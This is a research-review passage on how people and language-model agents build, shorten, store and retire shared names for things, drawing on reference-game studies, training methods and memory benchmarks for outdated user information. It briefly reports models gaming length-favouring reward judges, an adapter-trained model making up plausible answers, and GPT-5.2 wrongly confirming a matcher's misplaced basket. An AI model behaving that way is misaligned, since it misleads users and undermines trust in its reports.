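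Unlike human shorthand, those labels were short from the start, before the matcher had shown any sign of understanding them. GPT-5.5 kept them short because the prompt included an instruction to be brief. The labels worked when the matcher was another copy of GPT-5.5, but a partner who saw the baskets differently might not have understood them.

The difference in accuracy probably comes from what the agents could see. The prompts don't explain it, because Jones and colleagues' AI pairs reached 99% under a prompt that didn't mention brevity, and the baskets no longer caused a decline even with the gentler prompt. In the first basket study, the model had the text of past rounds but not the pictures, because a human player couldn't look back at them either. But a person remembers roughly what "the tall one with the dark handle" looked like, while the model had only the words. The later study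 put the old pictures and the results of each round back into the context window. It also changed how the matcher saw its own progress, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement.

The reasoning setting may also have contributed. Zeng, Li and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to keep replies quick. In follow-up games with reasoning on, AI pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the last round, compared with 77% without it. The researchers emphasize that accuracy still didn't rise steadily, but it didn't clearly fall either. They ran each variant only once or twice, too few times to establish whether reasoning made the difference.

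Role swapping could have helped Jones and colleagues' pairs, since each agent had to use the descriptions as both director and matcher, but none of these studies varied role swapping separately from other factors. It can't be essential for accuracy, because Zeng, Paige and colleagues' agents did well with fixed roles.

The stopping rule in Wang, Mishra and colleagues' study affects what the success rate means. Each piece carried a two-letter tag that the agents used in place of a mouse click, and the session ended as soon as a director broke the rules by revealing one. All 45 sessions ended this way, and there were exactly 45 unsuccessful rounds. The researchers report that failures became more likely as the game went on, but these failures seem to be the rounds in which a director revealed a tag, not rounds in which a matcher misunderstood a description.

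In nearly all these games, both AI players were copies of the same model. Zeng, Li and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models, and accuracy was usually much lower. It fell from 92% to 50% when GPT-5.2 directed Gemini 3 Pro, and never rose above 50% when GPT-5.2 directed Claude Opus 4.5. Each pairing again played only one or two games, but the results fit the idea that copies do well together because they see and describe things alike. Success between copies is therefore poor evidence of how a model will do with a user.

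### How people talk to a machine

People also change their wording when the partner is a machine. In experiments that Holly Branigan and colleagues published in 2011, participants took turns naming and choosing pictures with what they believed was either a person or a computer. The partner's responses were scripted in both cases. Participants reused the partner's name for a picture more often when they thought the partner was a computer, especially if it seemed basic rather than advanced. They apparently preferred words they knew the machine could handle.

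Something similar happens with current models. In one of Zeng, Li and colleagues' games, a person described a rabbit-shaped basket, and GPT-5.2 asked whether it was the one with "little feet". The person began mentioning the feet in later rounds and, by the fourth, had stopped mentioning the rabbit's red eyes, but GPT-5.2 mentioned them again when it confirmed its choice. The person had adapted to the model's wording, while the model kept adding unnecessary details.

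In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw the finished pattern and told the other which four of 24 pieces to use and where to put them. The same pieces came up in all four puzzles, so names for them would have been useful, but the pairs did not become more accurate. According to a summary by Zeng, Paige and colleagues, people were more likely to adopt the model's names for the pieces than the model was to adopt theirs.

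People who adopt a language model's words don't necessarily write shorter messages. Jones and colleagues found that students wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Most of the students suspected that they were talking to an AI, which may have made them more explicit. But GPT-5 also chose the wrong figure more often than a person would, and people also keep their descriptions long when a human listener makes repeated mistakes. An experimenter could separate these possible causes by telling people that their human partner is an AI and checking whether they still write more.

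People may also put less effort into fixing misunderstandings with an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they thought they were talking to an AI. In Zeng, Li and colleagues' study, several human matchers asked GPT-5.2 questions at first and then seemed to give up. One matcher told the model that it was describing a basket the matcher had already placed. The model replied that this was correct and left the matcher with the wrong basket. Players rated human partners at about 4.7 out of 5 for adaptability and GPT-5.2 at about 2.7.

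When people adopt an agent's wording, it becomes harder to tell whose convention a phrase is. If the agent keeps writing "the deduplicated March table", an analyst may start writing it too, because she has learned that it works. The phrase is then a convention between them, but it is weak evidence that she likes it or would use it with her colleagues.

### Newer models and the limits of one session

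OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in these studies. The most recent models they tested are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) had both play the matcher, mostly with descriptions from the first round of successful human games. In some runs, the model got the full description, with or without the chance to ask questions. In others, it got one vague detail or nothing and had to find out the rest by asking.

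Even in its best condition, GPT-5.5 scored 25 percentage points below the human matchers across four sets of pictures, and 40 points below them on tangrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 7 points behind overall, matched people on one set of baskets, and did not differ reliably from them on tangrams. Conclusions about one company's model may therefore not hold for another's. The models did worst when they received no description and had to ask yes-or-no questions, although they asked the most questions in that condition. They were also often overconfident.

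Such gaps suggest that some of the trouble in mixed pairs is visual. A model that can't see a skater in a tangram will fail with "the ice skater" however well it keeps track of its partner. An agent that works with files doesn't have this problem, because it can open `sales_v2.csv` and check for duplicates. But players in Jones and colleagues' game learned after every round whether they had understood each other, and the analyst and her agent often don't get that feedback.

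All of these games, like most of the earlier experiments with people, took place within a single session. In most of the games, the model had the whole history in its context window and still wrote a full description each time. Storing and retrieving that history would give the model nothing it didn't already have. A saved instruction could do more, such as "when writing to this analyst, call `sales_v2.csv` 'the clean file'". GPT-5.5 followed explicit instructions to be brief and would probably follow this one, but something would first have to identify the name as worth saving. Other researchers have instead trained models to shorten their descriptions without being told to.

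## Can models be trained to build conventions?

In the last stage of training a chat model, people or other models usually compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that this mostly rewards the next reply, not the outcome of the whole conversation. But a convention saves effort only over many replies. A judge who reads the full description of a table once loses a few seconds, while an analyst who reads it every day for a month would rather see "the clean file".

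A model also loses nothing by using extra words, and the scoring used in training may even favor them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges preferred the more verbose reply about 60% of the time. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), longer replies reliably score higher whether or not they are more helpful, so training pushes models toward length. This may partly explain why the pairs of GPT-5 agents that Jones and colleagues tested barely shortened their descriptions.

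Developers can change what they reward in training. Wu and colleagues had a second model play the user for a few more turns after each reply, then scored the longer conversation on its result and how interactive it was, minus a penalty for length. On math problems, the trained model wrote about 2,400 tokens (word pieces) per conversation, down from 3,400. But a model can reduce such a penalty by writing less everywhere, and the study didn't examine whether names got shorter with use. To teach a model to shorten names with use, the training has to include things that come up repeatedly.

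### Rewarding the shortest description that works

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, built this repetition into simulated reference games. One model acted as the speaker and another as the listener, both based on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. Each game had four pictures and 20 turns, so every picture was the target five times. A turn went as follows:

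1. The speaker model received the pictures, the target and a record of all earlier turns, and wrote four alternative descriptions.
2. The listener model, which had the same pictures and record, chose a picture for each description.
3. The software took the shortest description that had led to the right choice and paired it with every alternative that was longer or had led to a wrong choice.
4. The software picked one of the four descriptions at random, added it to the record with the listener's choice, and started the next turn.

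After 500 such games with photographs, or 400 with tangrams, the researchers trained the speaker to make the better description in each pair more likely and the other less likely. They used no records of people forming conventions.

For example, the target might show a man on a beach with kites, and another photograph might also have kites. The speaker offers "a man flying two kites on a sandy beach", "the man on the beach", "man on beach" and "kites". The listener chooses the right photograph for the first three and the wrong one for the last. The rule ranks "man on beach" above each of the others, including "kites", which is shorter but failed.

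In CHAI, the weight *w* sets the trade-off between using fewer words and lowering the risk of error. This rule needs no such weight, because a successful description always ranks above a failed one and length matters only among successful ones. Vaduguru and colleagues chose pairs partly because, with a single score, they would have had to search for the right way to combine success and length.

The rule also doesn't compare a description with those from earlier turns, so it doesn't directly reward the speaker for shortening a description or reusing its words. The model can still learn to do both because the record changes which descriptions succeed. A two-word phrase that would mislead the listener in the first round may succeed in the fourth, once the record links a longer version of the phrase to the right picture.

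The researchers tested the trained speaker on new pictures with human listeners, who clicked on a picture and then saw the right answer. Over the five rounds with photographs, the speaker's messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one tangram game, the speaker dropped the detail "with triangle tail" after an early turn, and the listener still found the figure.

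By the last round, people responded faster to this model than to the comparison models, although part of the difference must come from having less to read. They preferred its tangram descriptions to those of the model without this training, but had no clear preference for either model's descriptions of photographs. The method worked less well on another open model, Pixtral 12B, whose descriptions of photographs shrank by only 13%.

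### Why both success and cost are needed

Vaduguru and colleagues trained two more versions of the speaker. One learned only from success, so any description that worked ranked above any that failed. In the kite example, "a man flying two kites on a sandy beach" would count as no worse than "man on beach". With human listeners, this version was more accurate than the main model, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. It reused its earlier words only by repeating whole messages.

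Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, found a similar tendency in a game without repetition. Training speakers with listeners that gave only a final choice raised people's accuracy at finding the target from 75% to as high as 86%, but it also lengthened descriptions from 15 words to as many as 24.

The other version learned only from message length, so the shorter description was always preferred. "Kites" would then be chosen over all the alternatives. With these short messages, the accuracy of the listener, GPT-5-mini, fell almost to chance on photographs, which is 25% with four pictures. The researchers didn't test this version with people, but people could hardly do well with descriptions that fit several of the pictures.

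### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from human-written dialogue in 2,000 television scripts. They used a program to find phrases that refer to the same thing, and kept cases in which a later phrase was shorter than the first. In an episode of *Frasier*, for instance, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade".

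Each case can provide two training pairs. One teaches the model to prefer "the parade" to the full name at the later point in the script. The other teaches it to prefer the full name at the first mention, so that it doesn't learn to use short names before anyone could understand them. The researchers extracted about 11,000 pairs of the first kind and 10,000 of the second. They also taught the model to write a special marker before any phrase for something already mentioned, which makes it decide whether a mention is new before choosing the words.

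Two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were trained and then tested on a reference game without pictures, so a model couldn't fail merely because it interpreted a picture differently from its partner. The speaker was given the names of four related household items, such as a dustpan, a kitchen broom, a laundry basket and a cleaning bucket, and had to describe one without using any of the words in those names. Each item came up six times, and GPT-4o-mini was the listener.

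| Speaker | Characters per message, first round | Characters per message, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma after training | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama after training | 48.4 | 41.6 |

Both trained models also introduced fewer new words as the game went on. Their listener became more accurate, starting slightly below the original models' accuracy and ending close to it. The original models often wrote longer messages over time and kept changing their wording.

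People's descriptions had shortened to an average of 17.3 characters by the last round. That figure excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, some of whom seem to have thought the task required it. Vaduguru and colleagues also found that 9 of 30 people describing photographs kept changing their descriptions. People therefore vary more in these games than the averages show, and the models' target is the behavior of the more consistent people.

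Some of the trained models' successes look less settled than human shorthand. In the last three rounds of one game, Llama called a teapot "the object that holds a liquid", then "the object that holds a hot liquid", then the first phrase again. Gemma shortened its description of a bowl to "the round thing", which worked only because the other items were a kettle, a butter dish and a set of dishes.

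The second test used real conversations in which an agent answered questions from official documents, for example about motor vehicle rules. The model had to complete a reply at a point where the human agent had shortened an earlier phrase. In the paper's example, a user asks about the size of an "official registered dealer sign", and a good reply says just "your sign". GPT-4o judged whether the trained or the original model's reply referred to things more concisely. Over 481 cases, the trained Gemma won 121 times and lost 45 times, and the trained Llama won 135 times and lost 46 times. Most of the remaining cases were ties. GPT-4o didn't assess whether the user would have understood the shorter phrase.

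Results on the two tests can differ. Hua and colleagues trained another version of Gemma on the preference pairs alone, without the marker or the stage for teaching it. This version did slightly better than the full method on the documents, but its messages got longer in the reference game. A model can therefore learn to shorten a phrase within one reply without learning to settle on a name over several rounds.

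### Does the model track its partner?

A model can learn to give short descriptions that work without forming a convention with its listener. Wright and Suhr also trained a speaker on a simulation of where a listener's eyes would move as each word arrived, rewarding words that drew the gaze to the target. Its descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, and people's success rate rose from 75% to 80%. Every description was a single message about a new picture, so the speaker and listener had no history to draw on.

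The models in the repeated games did more than this. They started with longer descriptions and dropped words as the record grew, so they were using the record. But that doesn't show that they were keeping track of a particular listener. In every game the record came from the present listener, so a model that simply shortened anything already mentioned could get the same results.

Hua and colleagues' training seems likely to teach the simpler rule. Their program tracks things through a script, but their selection method doesn't check whether the same character heard both mentions. In one training example, the marker appears in a stage direction, which isn't addressed to any character. Vaduguru and colleagues' training record includes the listener's choices, so it contains more information about the partner. Their speaker could have learned to keep using a long description after a mistake,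 as people do, but they don't report whether it did. Hua and colleagues leave it to future work to have models return to fuller descriptions after signs of confusion.

Neither paper tested what happens when a new partner takes over with the same items, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. Each participant in Vaduguru and colleagues' study played with two models, but the pictures were different in each game. Neither paper used Wang and colleagues' pseudo-pair control.

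In a new conversation with an empty record, both models would probably give full descriptions again. A group chat is harder because the record isn't empty when someone new joins. If a colleague joins the analyst's conversation with the agent, the earlier mentions of the March table are still in the context window, so a model that shortens anything already mentioned would write "the clean file" to someone who has never heard that name. Saved notes could cause the same mistake. If the software loads a note that describes the table in full, the model may treat the table as already mentioned, even though the person now asking has never seen the note. To test for this mistake, researchers could replace the listener halfway through a game, leave the record in place, and tell the model about the change.

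The models also learned to shorten only their own descriptions. In both reference games, the listener could choose an item but could not propose a name the way the analyst did when she coined "the clean file". Training a model to adopt a name its partner suggests would require games in which the partner can talk.

Neither paper tested whether anything lasts beyond the session. The habit of shortening lasts because it is in the weights, but a particular name is lost with the record of the game unless a memory system saves it. Vaduguru and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may produce more history than a model can use at once.

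### Names in the context or in the weights

An earlier method stored the names themselves in the model's weights. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) started with a small network that captioned photographs. After every turn with a human partner, they adjusted its weights in six small steps, making the partner's words more likely for the picture being discussed and less suited to the other three. In CHAI's terms, the original weights represent expectations about all partners, and the adjusted weights represent what the network has learned about this one.

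Fifty-seven people described photographs to this network, whose accuracy as the listener rose from 37% to 93% over six rounds. A copy with fixed weights received the same messages, and its accuracy stayed just above the 25% expected by chance. The improvement therefore did not come simply from people finding words that the original network already understood.

The network could also act as the speaker, and its descriptions got shorter. After each success, the software extracted the noun phrases from the description and trained the network on those as well, so success with a long description also made a shorter phrase from it, such as "living room", more likely. In simulations without this step, descriptions didn't shorten. When the researchers replaced it with a simple penalty for length, the network cut off the ends of its captions, shortening "a living room filled with lots of furniture"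 to "a living".

When the network learned one partner's words, its accuracy on other sets of pictures dropped by 10%. The researchers reduced this drop to 2% by penalizing changes in its captions for unrelated pictures.

Current methods for storing a user's information in a model's weights usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. The adapter can make the model worse at predicting unrelated text. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained a separate adapter for a model with 1.2 billion weights on each of 20 invented users' facts. On average, the model's prediction error on unrelated text more than tripled. Stronger models trained to follow instructions showed little visible harm in a test of reasoning about the user's facts.

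Whether a convention is stored in the context or in the weights matters most when it has to be removed. If the name "the clean file" is in the context window as text, the software can leave that text out of the next session, and the model will behave as if the name had never existed. Within a session, the old name stays in the context window along with any correction, and the model has to follow the correction.

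When a model learns a convention through training, its weights contain no separate entry for "the clean file" that a developer could delete. The developer can restore the original weights or discard the user's adapter, but either step also removes everything else the model has learned about that user. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) recommends keeping personal information in separate parts because removing one person's influence from weights that many users share is impractical without retraining the whole model.

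The developer could instead train the model on the new name until it replaces the old one. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues' method would make this slower, because the network keeps training on earlier turns to avoid forgetting them. It would keep relearning the old name unless someone removed the old examples. The few people who changed their descriptions a lot during the game got worse results than those who kept the same words, although the changing descriptions may also have been less clear.

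Li proposes a more selective way to edit weights. His system stores each fact in a few rows of a lookup table, which the model reads only when a particular sequence of words appears. In tests, editing those rows left predictions for unrelated text almost unchanged. A developer could in principle remove one name by restoring its rows. But the model looks up rows by wording, so "the clean file" would bring up the March table in every project where the analyst used the phrase.

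Even after a successful deletion, the agent has to recognize that it no longer knows what the name means. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) asked models about things that 50 invented users had never mentioned. A model that searched the user's history and had instructions to admit when it found nothing was right 99% of the time. A model with an adapter trained on the same history was right 9% of the time without such instructions and 53% with similar ones. It usually made up a plausible answer. An agent like that might open some other file when the analyst uses a deleted name, when it should ask which file she means.

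## When is a remembered convention out of date, and how should it be dropped?

An agent that can remove "the clean file" from its memory still has to work out when the name is out of date. Users rarely say so. The analyst is more likely to start working on a new table and expect the agent to notice the change, as a human colleague would.

### How people drop a name

Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, studied what happens to an agreed name when the situation changes. In their first experiment, nine pairs of students built toy animals from plastic pieces without seeing each other's work. They first had to find the right pieces in a bin without knowing what the pieces were for, and then fitted them to a half-finished animal.

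One pair called a piece "the wrench" while searching the bin, but "the leg" once they were building a lion. The analysis covered only names that the partner had accepted with a word such as "okay". Speakers were more likely to change these names in the building phase, and the changes were more often abrupt, with no earlier mention of the new name. On 16 occasions, a piece renamed in this way turned out not to fit, and each time the pair went back to the old name, so they had stopped using it without forgetting it.

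In the second experiment, 15 pairs solved a sliding puzzle whose tiles showed animals, some as tangrams and some as ordinary drawings. Some tiles stayed covered until the pair moved them, so a pair that had been calling a tangram "the camel" might uncover a drawing of a camel halfway through.

Speakers added a distinguishing word to 19.6% of their references before the second camel appeared and to 53.2% afterward, using phrases like "the origami camel" and "the real camel". For drawings alone, the rate rose from 6.7% to 35.8%, although speakers could have kept "the camel" for the drawing and found another name for the tangram.

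How often a pair had used the old name made no detectable difference to whether they changed it. In Brennan and Clark's experiments, frequent use did make pairs keep "pennyloafer" longer, but that name still identified one picture, whereas "the camel" no longer did. Frequent use may matter only while the old name still works. But 15 pairs are too few to settle this, and the estimate is consistent with each earlier use lowering the odds of a change by about a fifth.

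An agent could drop a remembered name when a new file makes it ambiguous. For example, once the agent removes the duplicates from the April table, "the clean file" could mean either the March or the April file, so the agent can start writing "the clean March file" before anyone opens the wrong one. To do this, it has to check each new file against the names already in memory.

### What a partner's wording reveals

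The words a partner chooses also provide evidence about a name. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016), in *What's in a Name?*, trained two people as experts on an invented game full of named creatures. The experts guided 32 newcomers through the game. The next day, each expert did a matching task with some of the newcomers they had guided and some of the other expert's, and estimated which names each newcomer knew.

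Before the task, the experts were right 80% of the time about their own newcomers and 68% of the time about the others. Afterward they were right about 79% of the time for both groups. They had learned from the newcomers' wording, taking a name as a sign that the person knew it and a description as a sign that the person didn't. When one newcomer mentioned "King Floogelor", a creature from the end of the game, the expert raised his estimates for every name. In a second experiment, when a partner used one name, people inferred which other names that partner was likely to know.

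By the same reasoning, if the analyst suddenly writes "the March table without the duplicate rows", she may have stopped relying on the short name. This is weak evidence, because the newcomers used only a description for 48% of the items whose names they knew. The study also had just two experts, who filled in dozens of questionnaires about their partners' knowledge and so had unusual reason to think about it. One long description shouldn't end a convention, but several in a row might.

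### Giving old evidence less weight

CHAI, Hawkins and colleagues' model, can give recent evidence more weight than old evidence. Their reasons are that a partner's usage may change, which makes old observations a poorer guide, and that an early misunderstanding could otherwise cause trouble long afterward.

With discounting, the model's score for a possible meaning of a word is

log(prior probability) + Σ βᵗ × log(probability of the observation *t* steps back, given that meaning).

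The most recent observation has *t* = 0 and full weight. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies each probability by βᵗ, which would have no effect because the same factors apply to every meaning and cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The paper's simulation results do change with β, so the weight presumably belongs on the logarithm, as it does here.

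Many of the simulations use β = 0.8. The weights are then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, however long the history is. A year of consistent use therefore counts for no more than five fresh observations. Suppose the analyst has used "the clean file" for the March table fifty times and then starts using it for the April table. If each use is equally informative and both tables start out equally likely, the evidence shifts as follows.

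| Uses for the April table so far | Weight of evidence for March | Weight of evidence for April |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.95 |

Four contrary uses are enough to outweigh the fifty old ones. It would take 51 without discounting (β = 1) and 25 with β = 0.98.

The right amount of discounting depends on how often conventions change, which the agent doesn't know in advance. In the simulations, pairs with too little discounting improved quickly but never reached perfect accuracy. With too much, the latest observation could outweigh all earlier ones, and pairs had trouble building any shared history.

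No single value of β suits every convention. Suppose the analyst has a table called "the auditors' copy" that she mentions once a quarter. If every exchange with her counts as a step, twenty exchanges about other things reduce the weight of the last mention to about 1%, and the agent loses a name that is still valid. If only uses of that name count as steps, the agent keeps the name between mentions, but it also keeps it if a colleague deletes the table.

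Discounting is also slow to adapt to a sudden change. In the example, the agent would open the March table four times before it switched, even if it learned of its mistake each time. One sentence from the analyst, such as "from now on the clean file is the April one", should be enough to make it switch. A fuller model could treat that sentence as very strong evidence, but the simulated partners observe only which object a word referred to and never discuss the words themselves.

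The builders in Ibarra and Tanenhaus's study chose whether to say "the wrench" based on what they were doing at the time. They could drop the name without first seeing four contrary examples, and could return to it immediately. An agent could do the same if it stored each name with its scope, but not if it stored only a strength for each name.

### When nobody says that anything has changed

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when something a user said earlier no longer holds, even if the user never says so. In these "implicit conflicts", a later remark makes an earlier belief about the user untenable, but nobody has denied the belief, corrected it or called it outdated.

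In a Type I conflict, the user's earlier and later remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take it into account.

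The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the pairs of remarks, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each remark became part of a short conversation, which the researchers placed among 48 unrelated ones to make a history of about 150,000 tokens. They then asked three separate questions about each scenario, for a total of 1,200. In the cycling example, the questions work like this:

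- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the cycling for granted and asks for a new scenic route.
- An everyday request comes from the user, who has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows are memory systems running on GPT-4o mini.

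| Model or system | Type I, direct | Type I, false premise | Type I, everyday | Type II, direct | Type II, false premise | Type II, everyday | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 1.5 | 42 | 25 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
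| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 9 | 0 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. It nearly always recognized a Type I change when asked directly, but it usually accepted the old state when a question assumed it. Other models almost never challenged a false premise. Type II conflicts were harder for nearly every system.

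The automatic judge that graded the answers agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time in a sample of 240. For everyday requests, it rejected one in six answers that people accepted, so the true scores in those columns are probably somewhat higher.

### Finding the new information and not using it

Chao and colleagues found that LightMem often failed these questions even when it had retrieved the later remark. LightMem stores short notes about each conversation and retrieves the 20 most relevant ones for a question. It retrieved the later remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56.1% of those wrongly. When it had retrieved the remark, it failed 99% of the questions with false premises and 78.6% of the everyday requests.

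In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The system said so when asked directly, but when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it began with advice about Seattle. Among the notes it retrieved for this question, the old note ranked first and the best note about Austin ranked tenth.

Much of the problem began when LightMem stored the new information. The old note was among its three candidates for revision in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old notes for updating. It kept the rest alongside the new information, with nothing to indicate which was current. LightMem ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by late 2026, so a stronger one might judge better at both stages.

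Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an outdated note lowers a model's accuracy. They gave two small open models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. In one condition, the model saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated fact.

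However, the outdated facts were often true in the real world, and the current ones were invented. For example, the models had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, when the outdated statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. Some of the errors may therefore come from what the models learned in training. Training doesn't teach a model which table an analyst calls "the clean file", so the model might be less likely to keep using the old meaning after it changes.

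### Revising memory at write time

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built, resolves conflicts when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It sorts what it knows about a user into ten areas, such as health, work and transport, each with several more specific slots. After each conversation, it does the following:

1. It extracts remarks that bear on the user's current situation, such as the broken leg.
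2. It looks for older memories that the change could affect. It searches the same slot, then related areas (an injury may affect transport), and then a limited number of memories from elsewhere.
3. A language model decides whether each of these memories still holds, is out of date, needs replacing, or has become unsafe to rely on without a clear successor.
4. The system marks outdated memories as stale but keeps them. If it knows only that the old value is unsafe, it marks the current value as unknown.

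CUPMEM checks each incoming question for stale assumptions. If it finds one, it blocks the assumption and answers from the memories that are still active.

With GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests, which are closest to normal use, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55% without any memory system. CUPMEM also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with about $0.02 for LightMem.

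Part of the gain may also come from a greater tendency to doubt any memory, right or wrong. Every scenario in STALE contains a conflict, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a system for discarding memories that are still right. A system that answered every direct question by saying the information might be outdated could score well. With a real user, it would keep questioning names that still work.

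### Newer models and changing preferences

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both changed and unchanged preferences. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event alters some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. For example, someone who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The model has to choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of them fits the old preference.

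The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. The outdated reply accounted for 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of the errors in the main test therefore had another cause. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without the history.

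Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. When the user also stated the change in one added sentence, their scores were 22 and 11 points higher than with the relevant conversations alone. The models could use a stated change but often failed to infer one. Human annotators who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event could usually infer the change, and a majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases.

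The two models scored lower, at 21.5% and 42.0%, when they wrote notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. Revising memory while writing notes helps only if the model identifies the change at that point. If it misses the change, its notes can also omit the evidence for it.

The same researchers asked 160 people to rate their own preferences before and after an experience they had planned. In 17.5% of 470 cases, at least two of the six preferences the person had linked to the experience changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Few of these experiences were upheavals like a broken leg, and the figure excludes smaller shifts. Still, an agent that dropped related preferences after every new experience would usually discard some that the user still held.

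*AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations between people and models, also reports that current models handle changing preferences badly. *PERMA* (2026) tests whether agents can piece together preferences that develop over a series of events. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a user no longer liked spicy food and pork. A model that kept rewriting its memory as a summary crossed out the old preferences, while a memory that retrieved passages by similarity had no way to rank old passages lower.

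### From facts about a user to conventions

STALE covers topics such as users' locations, health, routines and preferences, but it doesn't test names that a user and an agent have agreed on. The failure to act on retrieved information probably affects these names too, because memory can contain both an old and a new meaning of "the clean file", just as it contained both Seattle and Austin.

The results on false premises are also relevant, since anyone who uses a convention assumes that it still holds. When the analyst says "Run the totals on the clean file," she assumes that "the clean file" has one current meaning. The model should reject the false assumptions in STALE, but the analyst has some table in mind, and the agent has to find out which.

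Common sense is also less help with conventions than with facts. An agent can use it to infer that a person with a broken leg won't cycle to work. If corrected March data arrive on Wednesday, the agent can infer that the old meaning of "the clean file" is now doubtful, but not whether the analyst will use the name for the corrected table, keep it for the old one or drop it. CUPMEM's "unknown" label would therefore be useful more often for conventions. When the meaning is unknown, the agent could ask the analyst, avoid the name until her use makes the meaning clear, or propose a new meaning by writing "the clean file, now with Wednesday's corrections".

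### Replace, suspend or delete

"Dropping" a convention can mean three different things, and they leave different information in memory.

| What has happened | What the agent should do | What stays in memory |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst now uses "the clean file" for the April table | Replace the old meaning | The April meaning as current, and the March meaning with the date it ended |
| For two weeks she works with a client who uses the name for another table | Suspend the convention during that work | The March meaning, with a note of when it applies again |
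| The agent misheard her and she never used the name that way | Delete the entry | Nothing |

After a convention is replaced, its old meaning still helps explain past work. If the analyst asks in June why a March report includes the phrase "figures from the clean file", the agent needs to know what the phrase meant then. But Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest that loading both meanings for every request is risky. They recommend that memory systems mark outdated items as inactive and preserve their history. The software could then leave the March meaning out of the context window unless a question concerns March.

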